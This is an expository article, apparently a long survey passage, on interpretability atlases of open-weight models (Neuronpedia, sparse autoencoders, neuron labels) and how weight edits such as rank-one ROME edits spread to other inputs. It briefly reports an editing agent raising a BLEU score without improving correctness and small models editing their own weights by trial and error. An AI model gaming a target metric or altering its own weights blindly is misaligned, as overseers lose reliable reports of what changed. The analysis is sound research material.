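# Using interpretability atlases of open-weight models to edit weights safely, and the risks of blind edits

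## Atlases of a model's internals, and edits made with and without one

An interpretability atlas is a catalogue of the internal parts, or units, of a neural network. A unit may be a single neuron, a direction in the network's internal vectors, or a piece of one of its weight matrices. Each unit has a label for what it seems to represent and, usually, some samples of text on which it is most active. Atlases now exist for many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and edit directly. Someone editing such a model can use an atlas to look for the unit behind an unwanted behaviour and change only that unit.

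*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen laboratories and universities, lists editing parameters among the field's goals. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the hope in lay terms as finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty, hallucination or bias, then redesigning them.

### The parts of a language model

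A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text using those weights. They change with every token and last only until the computation ends.

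Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers built to one design. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, describe a small one in detail: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.54 billion weights and 28 layers. For each token this model keeps a vector of 1,536 numbers, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds corrections to it and passes it on. With h for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

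h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, and the MLPs hold three quarters of this model's weights. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Because every layer adds to the same vector, a direction in that vector's space can keep one meaning across many layers. A direction that appears to represent one concept is called a feature.

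Each MLP in this model contains 8,960 neurons, which makes 250,880 in all. A neuron computes a single number from the incoming stream, its activation a, and then adds a fixed vector w to the stream in proportion to that number:

MLP(h) = a₁(h)·w₁ + a₂(h)·w₂ + … + a₈₉₆₀(h)·w₈₉₆₀.

Each vector w is one column of a weight matrix. Overwriting that column's 1,536 numbers in the model file permanently changes what the neuron contributes on every prompt that activates it.

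Users reach a closed model through a website or a programming interface and can change only its input. They can download an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, as files of numbers. A few lines of code load a matrix W, add a matrix of changes Δ, and save the sum W′ = W + Δ in its place. This requires no training run or permission, and the new file runs in the same way as the old one. The difficulty is choosing Δ, because the files contain 1.54 billion numbers and no description of any of them.

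### What an atlas lists

Sharkey and colleagues split reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. An atlas contains the results of the first two steps, and sometimes of a little testing. Atlases differ mainly in how their makers divide the network.

The simplest choice is to label individual neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used language models to label all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activity. The researchers ran Llama over a million chats and a large sample of web text, and kept the excerpts on which each neuron was most active. An "explainer" model received 10 to 20 of those excerpts, with the active words marked, and proposed a description; the researchers sampled 25 proposals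 per neuron. A "simulator" model then used each description to predict, token by token, how active the neuron would be on 25 fresh excerpts. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, and the highest-scoring description became the label. Five of the fresh excerpts were random text, which lowered the scores of descriptions broad enough to fit anything.

For one neuron in the last layer, for example, a proposal that it responds to mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08, while a proposal that it responds to word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. On the neurons that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. At the reported $0.046 or so per neuron, describing the whole model would cost roughly $21,000. The score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron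 is active, not what the model would do if someone changed the neuron.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, so a single label describes them poorly. *NeuronScope* (2026) keeps the neuron as the unit of analysis, but sorts its activity into clusters of meaning and refines a description against its measured activity. The more common response is to stop using neurons as the unit of analysis. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains that the leading hypothesis for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In Astral Codex Ten's simplified example, neurons 1 and 2 fire together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread", so no single neuron stands for any of the three concepts.

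A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F.

Here b is a constant vector (the bias), each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the text at hand, which is zero or positive. The number of features F is usually far larger than the length of x. If x̂ stands for the right-hand side, training looks for the dictionary that makes this quantity small:

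‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active features and so keeps most strengths at exactly zero on any one token. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction of x. Trainers fix each direction at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features on each token. Features are then labeled in the same way as neurons, using the texts on which each feature is strongest. Researchers disagree about how closely the resulting features match what the model actually uses.

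A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input rather than reproducing the activations it takes in. Its features therefore describe a step of computation and not only a state. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. *ICA Lens* (2026) gets its directions from independent component analysis, an older statistical method, so it needs no newly trained dictionary.

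All of these are maps of activations, and an editor has to change weights. Knowing that a feature exists does not tell anyone which weights produce it or use it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that SAEs and transcoders describe the network with functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes it hard to turn what they reveal into a precise change of parameters. Their alternative is to catalogue pieces of the weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

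W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the direction v is present in the input and outputs the direction u scaled by that amount. Researchers describe this as reading v and writing u. A matrix of this form is called rank-one, and a rank-one edit adds such a matrix to W.

A matrix splits into rank-one components in infinitely many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues impose conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any given input. Removing any combination of the others should not disrupt the output, even if an optimiser picks the combination to do the most harm. They applied the method to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they had trained themselves. It produced 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were in use, about 205 of them on an average token.

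In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) combine the two approaches by learning a dictionary of activation features and a set of weight components together. Each component is paired with a feature, and a single switch turns both on or off. The training objective is the sum of the error in reproducing the matrix's output, the error in reproducing the activations, and a sparsity term. The largest model they used was Qwen-3-8B, in which they decomposed only one matrix, into 36,864 components.

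The finest-grained catalogue, Weightpedia, lists weights one at a time. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes this project, in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim study a small OpenAI model with unusually few nonzero weights. They set a single weight to zero, measure how far the model's output shifts over many samples of text, and look at the samples where it shifts most. Weightpedia therefore starts from causal tests, whereas the labels that Choi and colleagues produced rest on observing when a unit is active.

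### What Neuronpedia holds

Most public atlases are on one website, Neuronpedia. It began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI model, and one of its first experiments was collecting explanations from volunteers. As of late 2026, it offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and users can search across 50 million features and other vectors. It covers models ranging from Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

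Neuronpedia's collections include Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind, which supplies SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had 8.6 million neurons for nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. In June it had added a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the sub-units of attention blocks, across 37 models. Nearly all of this material describes activations. Much less is available on the weights themselves, and what exists covers small models.

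The atlas entry for feature 25,847 in one SAE for Pythia-70M labels it "mentions of 'people' in various contexts". The entry lists the language model that wrote the label (GPT-4o mini), the dataset behind the examples, and the size of the dictionary (32,768 features), but it shows "No Scores" for the label. Another entry has three labels: an AI describing itself with "but" and "I", passages in which an assistant introduces itself, and the assistant's long, multi-paragraph explanations. These labels overlap, but an editor would expect different results from the same change depending on which label they used.

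### Surgical edits and their neighbours

A surgical edit is a small, targeted and lasting change to a model's weights, meant to alter only one behaviour. Koltcov and colleagues state the usual standard of success, which is that the edit changes the target behaviour and nothing else. Three other ways of changing a model resemble surgical editing.

Steering changes activations while the model runs, typically by adding a direction to the residual stream. It leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the user stops adding the direction. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples. A person picks the examples, but an optimisation procedure determines which weights change and by how much, so the person need not know anything about the units. Pruning removes weights to make the model smaller or faster, and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. Pruning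 one neuron of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct means setting 4,608 weights to zero.

Some of these categories overlap. Setting a neuron to zero to stop an unwanted behaviour is mathematically the same as pruning it, and only the purpose differs. Koltcov and colleagues point out that rewriting a neuron's output column works like a steering vector that is applied automatically whenever the neuron is active. Steering experiments can therefore inform weight edits, although a steering vector applied by hand affects only the text the user applies it to, while an edited column takes effect wherever its neuron fires.

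A surgical edit does not require an atlas. Language models have begun to make such edits through weight-space programming, which *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), following earlier work, defines as a general language model reading and writing another network's weights directly, without gradient training. In the best-known case, the editor worked without a ready catalogue and changed 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, 0.016% of the total, which raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tries to rule that out by instructing the editing model to identify the neurons, heads, directions or circuits responsible for a failure and to justify each change with evidence.

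### Degrees of blindness

A blind edit changes a model's weights along a direction whose effects outside the target behaviour are unknown. It risks collateral damage, which is any change in behaviour that the editor did not intend. Astral Codex Ten warns that concepts can be entangled in unexpected places, so removing one may disrupt abilities that seem unrelated to it. How blind an edit is depends on what the editor knows about the direction.

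Without a label, the editor has a direction, or just a set of numbers, but no description of what it represents. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, asked to edit their own weights, added random noise and guessed again when a test showed harm. A 27-billion-parameter model first measured a direction in its own activations and edited along it. This gave it a better basis for its edit than random noise, but measuring a direction doesn't reveal everything else that depends on it.

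Some atlas entries have **a label but no causal test**. They describe what a unit appears to represent, but nobody has changed the unit to see what happens. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) shows that such a label may not predict the effect of steering with the unit. Its experiments used neurons from a published catalogue to try to set a fictional character's attitude. The "Partner" neuron put words like "partner" into the replies without producing a partner's attitude, and the "Sleepy" neuron brought in talk of sleep. A neuron that the experimenters found through their own contrasting examples did make the character coldly guarded, but when they combined it with a catalogued affection neuron, the character became cute instead at every dose they tried. These steering trials left the weights unchanged, but an editor who had relied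 on the labels to edit the weights would have saved the mistake in the model.

In **a causal test on the target behaviour only**, the editor confirms that the change produces the intended result but checks nothing else. Koltcov and colleagues gave an editing agent a target metric called BLEU, which measures how closely the notation of an answer matches a reference. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, about 130,000 numbers, the agent raised BLEU on second-order differential equations by 24–32%. A separate check of mathematical correctness, which the agent could not access, showed no improvement. The edited model had only adopted the notation style of the reference answers. That outcome was harmless, but BLEU alone could not have shown whether the model's mathematical skill had improved, declined or stayed the same.

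A label and a causal test provide different information, and an editor may have one without the other. A direction with no label can still pass a test on the target, in which case the edit is blind only in the last sense. In all three cases, the editor has not measured the behaviours that the edit was not meant to change.

### The case for editing by atlas

The argument that an atlas can take the blindness out of an edit has four premises:

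1. The atlas names the units the model computes with, and misses little.
2. An editor can write a change to one unit into the weights without altering much else.
3. A unit's label and location tell the editor what to change.
4. Tests would reveal any damage.

Therefore an atlas can guide safe edits.

An edit is "safe" if it reaches its target with collateral damage small enough for the model's intended use. An atlas "guides" an edit only if using it gives better results than both random changes of the same size and a plain search over candidates. Koltcov and colleagues therefore compare their agent's edits with random ones.

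Each premise can fail while the others hold. If the atlas omits some of the units behind a behaviour, the editor can change a listed unit and the behaviour may continue through an unlisted one. If the atlas is complete but its units share weights, an exact change to one also alters its neighbours. Even if the labels are true and edits change only their targets, changing the unit that is active during a behaviour may not stop the behaviour. Choi and colleagues rely on the third premise when they hope to fix a problem by intervening on the components responsible for it. The fourth premise concerns the test suite rather than the atlas. If it fails, an edit may still be harmless, but the editor has no grounds for saying so.

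## Whether an atlas names the units a model computes with

The first premise of the case for atlas-guided editing is that an atlas names the units a model computes with and misses little. An atlas could list units the model uses but omit half of them, or it could account for nearly all of the model's activity with units the model doesn't use. An editor needs both parts of the premise to hold, because changing a unit the model doesn't use can have effects its label doesn't predict, and this can do as much harm as an omission. For several years most researchers thought single neurons were poor units and trained SAEs to find better ones. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons work well after all, so an editor may now find two rival kinds of atlas for the same weights.

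### Polysemanticity and superposition

The neuron-by-neuron approach began with image models. The 2020 essay *Zoom In* proposed studying individual neurons, and even individual weights, as closely as biologists study cells. It showed that InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects a dog's head by combining features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car by combining features for wheels and windows.

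Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, made it hard to treat single neurons as a model's units. In the standard example, which Anthropic (2023) gave to explain why it was looking for other units, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Setting that neuron to zero to stop the model recognising cats would probably also make it somewhat worse at recognising cars.

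The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, which people often treat as one thing. The difference matters for editing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons change with both concepts, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many dimensions as concepts. The two directions are at right angles, so an editor who finds them can change one concept without changing the other.

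When three concepts share the same two dimensions, the most even arrangement sets their directions 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two (the dot product of their unit vectors) is then −0.5, so adding one unit of the first concept lowers the reading of each of the others by half a unit. No choice of coordinates avoids this. This packing can work if the concepts rarely occur together.

Random directions overlap less in wider layers. The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions in it typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A model can fit far more than 4,096 directions into that space if each pair can overlap slightly.

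### Faults in SAE dictionaries

An SAE never reproduces the activations x exactly, and the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂ is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. If a dictionary explains 90% of the variance in the activations, e is still about 32% as long as x (measured from its average), because variance is based on squared length. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran the model on the reconstructed activations, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The atlas has no entries for e, so an editor could remove every listed feature connected with a behaviour and leave intact any part of it that depends on the error.

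Because of feature splitting, the number of features in a dictionary, F, determines whether an editor sees one unit to change or several. A small dictionary may have one feature for mentions of people, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate features for crowds, nations and employees. Neither is wrong, but someone who wants to edit the general concept of people and finds only the "crowds" feature will make only part of the intended edit.

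Absorption is harder to notice, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model has a feature s for words that begin with S and a feature t for the word "short", with perpendicular directions of length one. The activation for "short" is s + t. A dictionary with both directions reproduces it using two strengths of 1, so the penalty is 2. A dictionary that keeps s but replaces t with the combined direction (s + t)/√2 reproduces the same activation using one strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second dictionary. Its S feature does not activate on "short", because the "short" feature has absorbed the S direction.

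The atlas entry for the S feature would still show many words beginning with S, but it wouldn't show that "short" is missing. An edit that acts only when the S feature is active would skip "short", and removing the "short" feature would also remove some information about first letters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting and absorption among the reasons SAE features can be polysemantic, the problem SAEs were meant to fix.

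The features in a dictionary also depend on the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model and data with different seeds. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The runs may have found different parts of a larger set of real features, so that each dictionary is incomplete. Or they may have divided the same activity in different ways, so that many of the features are products of the training run rather than units the model computes with. The shared fraction alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, someone who edits weights using one atlas might have made a different edit with an atlas trained from another seed.

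Researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random, untrained weights and labelled the features automatically. On the usual summary measures, these features scored much like those from trained models. One possible reason is that text has a lot of structure before any model processes it. Even an untrained transformer gives each token its own fixed vector, and random layers may largely preserve the differences between these vectors. A feature that fires on the word "people" can therefore be labelled accurately even if the network computes nothing about people.

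In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter reported that several interpretability researchers consider the results valid but think the automatic labelling pipeline explains part of them. This partly defends SAEs, but it does little to defend atlases, whose labels come from the same kind of pipeline. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but an editor can't tell which ones from a good label score.

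### Connections that come from packing

Someone who wants to edit weights needs to know how the units are connected as well as what they are. The connections can be calculated directly from the weights, but superposition makes many of the results misleading. If d is the direction of an earlier feature, r is the input direction of a later feature, and W is the matrix between them, the connection from the first to the second is the number rᵀWd.

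Return to the three concepts packed into two dimensions, with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃. Suppose a unit in the next layer should respond to the first concept only. It can do so by reading the direction w = d₁, and its connections to the three concepts are then

w·d₁ = 1, w·d₂ = −0.5, w·d₃ = −0.5.

The last two are interference weights. They arise because three concepts share two dimensions, and they do not help the network. If the unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, they are usually harmless, because the second concept alone produces an input of −0.5 and the unit outputs zero. They matter only when concepts occur together. When the first and second are both present, the unit outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

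A person reading a diagram of these connections would see that the second concept inhibits the unit, and could easily think of a reason why it should. They couldn't spot the mistake from the size of the number, since training could also produce a connection of −0.5 that serves a purpose.

Deleting the unwanted connection makes things worse. The three directions add up to zero, so the three connections must too, whatever w is. The weights hold only two independent numbers, so an editor can't set all three connections separately. Keeping the first at 1 and setting the second to 0 forces the third to −1. The first and third concepts then cancel completely when they occur together, and the unit misses what it is meant to detect.

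In a real model the overlaps are much smaller and there are many more of them. Two layers with 32,768 features each have about 1.07 billion possible connections. If every feature had 100 connections that mattered to the computation, these would make up 0.3% of the total, and an editor would have to find them among a billion small numbers produced by packing. Researchers can narrow the search to connections between features that are active together on actual text. This removes many of the irrelevant connections, but the result then depends on which texts they chose.

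### The evidence for neurons

Circuit tracing is a search for the few units that carry one behaviour on particular texts. Arora and colleagues used it to compare neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. After an unfinished sentence such as "The parents", the model should rank "are" above "is"; a partner sentence with "The parent" reverses the right answer. They used four sentence patterns, some with distracting nouns before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they ranked units by their estimated influence on 300 sentence pairs, kept the top k as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

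They measured the behaviour as m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To switch units off, they held them at their average activity. Faithfulness asks how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left running:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything off) / (m of the full model − m with everything off).

Completeness applies the same formula with the circuit switched off and everything else running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Completeness is more useful to an editor, because a low score means that switching off the listed units removes the behaviour and that unlisted units don't produce it instead.

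Earlier comparisons had set SAEs against the coordinates of the MLP's output vector. Each coordinate is a mixture of neurons, combined by the MLP's last weight matrix, and none has any special role. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a slight lead, but it disappeared when they replaced the usual way of estimating influence with RelP. This method replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the text at hand. The tests themselves still ran on the original model.

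With these changes, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison favored SAEs by counting their reconstruction error as one of the units. Neurons have no such error because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so an atlas that lists every neuron fully covers the MLPs, though not the attention blocks. The result also held without the partner sentences. In a second experiment, on questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the researchers found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as city to state, and could change the answer by steering them.

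This is good evidence that an editor can find the neurons behind a narrow grammatical behaviour, but it does not show that those neurons do nothing else. One of the 200 neurons that matter for "are" and "is" could also play an unrelated role in processing computer code, and an agreement test would never reveal it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closer to that problem by examining what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so its output may have a consistent meaning even if its triggers seem unrelated. In their example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron fires, from the catalogue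 by Choi and colleagues, does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This suggests that an atlas meant for editing should describe outputs. But even though the "John" neuron is easy to understand, it isn't a safe place to edit the model's information about password crackers, because the same change would also affect its information about the Gospel.

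Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, but an editor who could read each of them would still have to find them all. In the same paper, neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

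### Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B

Nick Cammarata made the boldest claim for neurons in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped establish the older view.

His main example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. In a language model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

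Cammarata explains most such cases by recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it adds meanings related to its original one, and can then add meanings related to those. One neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Because each meaning is related to the one before, a person who follows the chain can understand the result. Superposition would instead group unrelated things because they seldom occur together.

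He attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's neurons to weak tools and to architectural faults that overloaded its later layers. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, he finds 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. This result is useful for designing new networks, but less so for someone who has downloaded a finished model and must work with its existing neurons.

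In most recent language models, a neuron computes two numbers from the incoming stream, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them. The product can be positive or negative, so the same neuron adds its vector w on some texts and subtracts it on others. Each sign is called a pole, and a neuron's two poles can have different meanings. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

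Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, which makes 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles. If the estimated shares hold across the model, between 65,536 and 131,072 poles remain unexplained, or 1,024 to 2,048 in every layer, and about 229,000 more serve two functions. The grammatical circuits that Arora and colleagues found needed only about 200 neurons, so a behaviour of that size could fit many times over among the unexplained poles. There is no particular reason to think that anything dangerous is among them, but the percentages do not rule it out.

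The 90% also includes poles with one main meaning and some offshoots. These count as successes for interpretation, but an edit affects the offshoots too. For example, silencing the "iy" neuron would also change something about "do it yourself". Cammarata may well be right that V shapes unite cats and cars, but silencing that neuron would still damage both. His account does offer a better chance of foreseeing the damage, since the other meanings should be related to the main one and so easier to look for.

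A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November, along with a neuron atlas. The paper describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It sorts each neuron's activity into modes according to the circuits in which the neuron takes part, and it compares neurons with random directions, the kind of control that the random-transformer result made necessary. One neuron in the appendix has Colorado as its main subject and a rare mode for tornadoes. If a catalogue listed only the main mode, an editor would not know that changing this neuron could also affect text about tornadoes, and testing could easily miss the effect because few test texts would mention them.

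Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection matters because the estimate depends on that definition. With enough freedom in wording, someone can find a phrase that covers almost any list of triggers, but a phrase chosen after seeing the list may not predict the next trigger.

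How many neurons count as interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons, depends heavily on the standard used. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of them in 2023 and now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The 1.7% represents the 5,203 neurons for which, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 produced short explanations that captured more than half of the variance in activity. Having one main meaning is a looser requirement than having a short description that predicts most of the activity. Some of the rise surely reflects better tools, and some of it the looser standard. The stricter test matters more for editing, because an edit will change without warning any activity that the label fails to predict.

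Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. He told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture from single neurons, because a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when it fires together with one for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 5.4 trillion possible pairs of poles, and no atlas lists them. Cammarata partly anticipates this objection. He argues that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching it for one behaviour such as deception, which he expects to be made of finer parts that nobody has named yet. If it is, a present-day atlas probably has no entry for deception that an editor could look up.

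Most of the strongest figures come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in them. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with the company. Work from other organisations, by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, supports the general claim that neurons are better units than researchers had thought, but neither group repeated the audit of Qwen3-32B.

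Neuron outputs would overlap even if every neuron were clean. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, and all of them write into a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. At most 5,120 vectors can be at right angles to one another there, so a single layer has five times as many output vectors as could be fully separate, and the whole model has 320 times as many. This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, which concerns each neuron's job. But later layers receive only the sum of all neuron outputs, so a change to one correctly labelled neuron reaches them mixed with the outputs of all the others.

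## How an edit is written into weights, and how it spreads

The second premise of the case for atlas-guided editing is that an editor can write a change to one unit into the weights without altering much else. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact that a language model states, such as the city where a landmark stands. These edits seldom start from an atlas, but they test the premise well because the formula used to compute each change also gives the share of the change that reaches any other input to the edited layer.

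### A fact as a key and a value

An MLP adds Wk to the residual stream at each token, where k is the list of its neuron activations on that token and W is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W as a store that maps keys to values. The key k stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v = Wk encodes what the model has learned about it. To change a fact, the editor changes W so that the subject's key retrieves a different value.

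The crudest edit changes a single neuron's column, which affects every text that activates the neuron, in proportion to the strength of the activation. An edit can be more selective if its effect depends on a combination of neurons. Meng and colleagues derived the best combination under one assumption about W, and called their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Collect the keys of everything the layer already stores as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. The assumption is that W is the matrix for which WK comes closest to V in total squared error. For a target key k* and a new value v*, ROME looks for a matrix W′ that keeps this error as small as possible while retrieving the new value exactly:

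minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*.

Let C = KKᵀ. Because W minimises the same error without the condition, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. The condition brings in an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), and W′ satisfies W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Multiplying by k* and requiring the result to equal v* gives the remaining unknown:

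Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Nobody can list every key a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. For k*, they placed the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings and averaged the activations at the name's last token. They optimised v* to make the model predict the new answer without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". They chose the layer by causal tracing, which finds the activations that matter most to an answer, and none of these steps requires any labels.

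### How much another key receives

Any other key k meets the same edited matrix. Its value changes by

(W′ − W)k = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The first factor is the full change the editor intended for the target. It is multiplied by the leakage fraction, which is 1 for the target itself.

For example, a layer might have two neurons and a diagonal C with entries 4 and 1, so the first neuron is more active than the second on ordinary text. If the target's key is k* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1.25. Another Seattle landmark has the key (1, 0), which shares only the more active neuron with the target. Its leakage fraction is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

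Suppose the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris by raising the score of "Paris" by 10 points relative to "Seattle". If later layers pass the change on in proportion, the other landmark's score for "Paris" rises by 2 points. If "Seattle" led by 5 points for that landmark, it still leads by 3, and a test of only the top answer would miss the change. The model would place the landmark in Paris too if "Seattle" had led by only 1 point.

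Without C, the same landmark would have received half the change, since it shares one of the target's two active neurons. The factor C⁻¹ shifts the edit from neurons that are active on much of the text to rarer ones. This reduces the edit's effect on the average text but increases it on texts that depend on the rare neuron. A subject with the key (0, 1), for example, receives 80% of the change. A text can also receive more than the intended change. If the target's key were (1, 0), any text that activated the busy neuron three times as strongly would receive three times the intended change.

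An editor can compute the leakage fraction for any text by running the text through the model and recording its key. The editor can use an atlas to choose which texts to try, because it lists the texts on which the neurons in k* are most active, but its labels do not include the fraction.

### Deleting a concept

Someone who wants to remove a concept altogether, rather than change one fact, can delete its direction. Let d be the concept's direction, with length one. Deleting it from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along d:

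x′ = x − (d·x)d.

To make the deletion permanent, the editor replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − d(dᵀW), which is again a rank-one edit.

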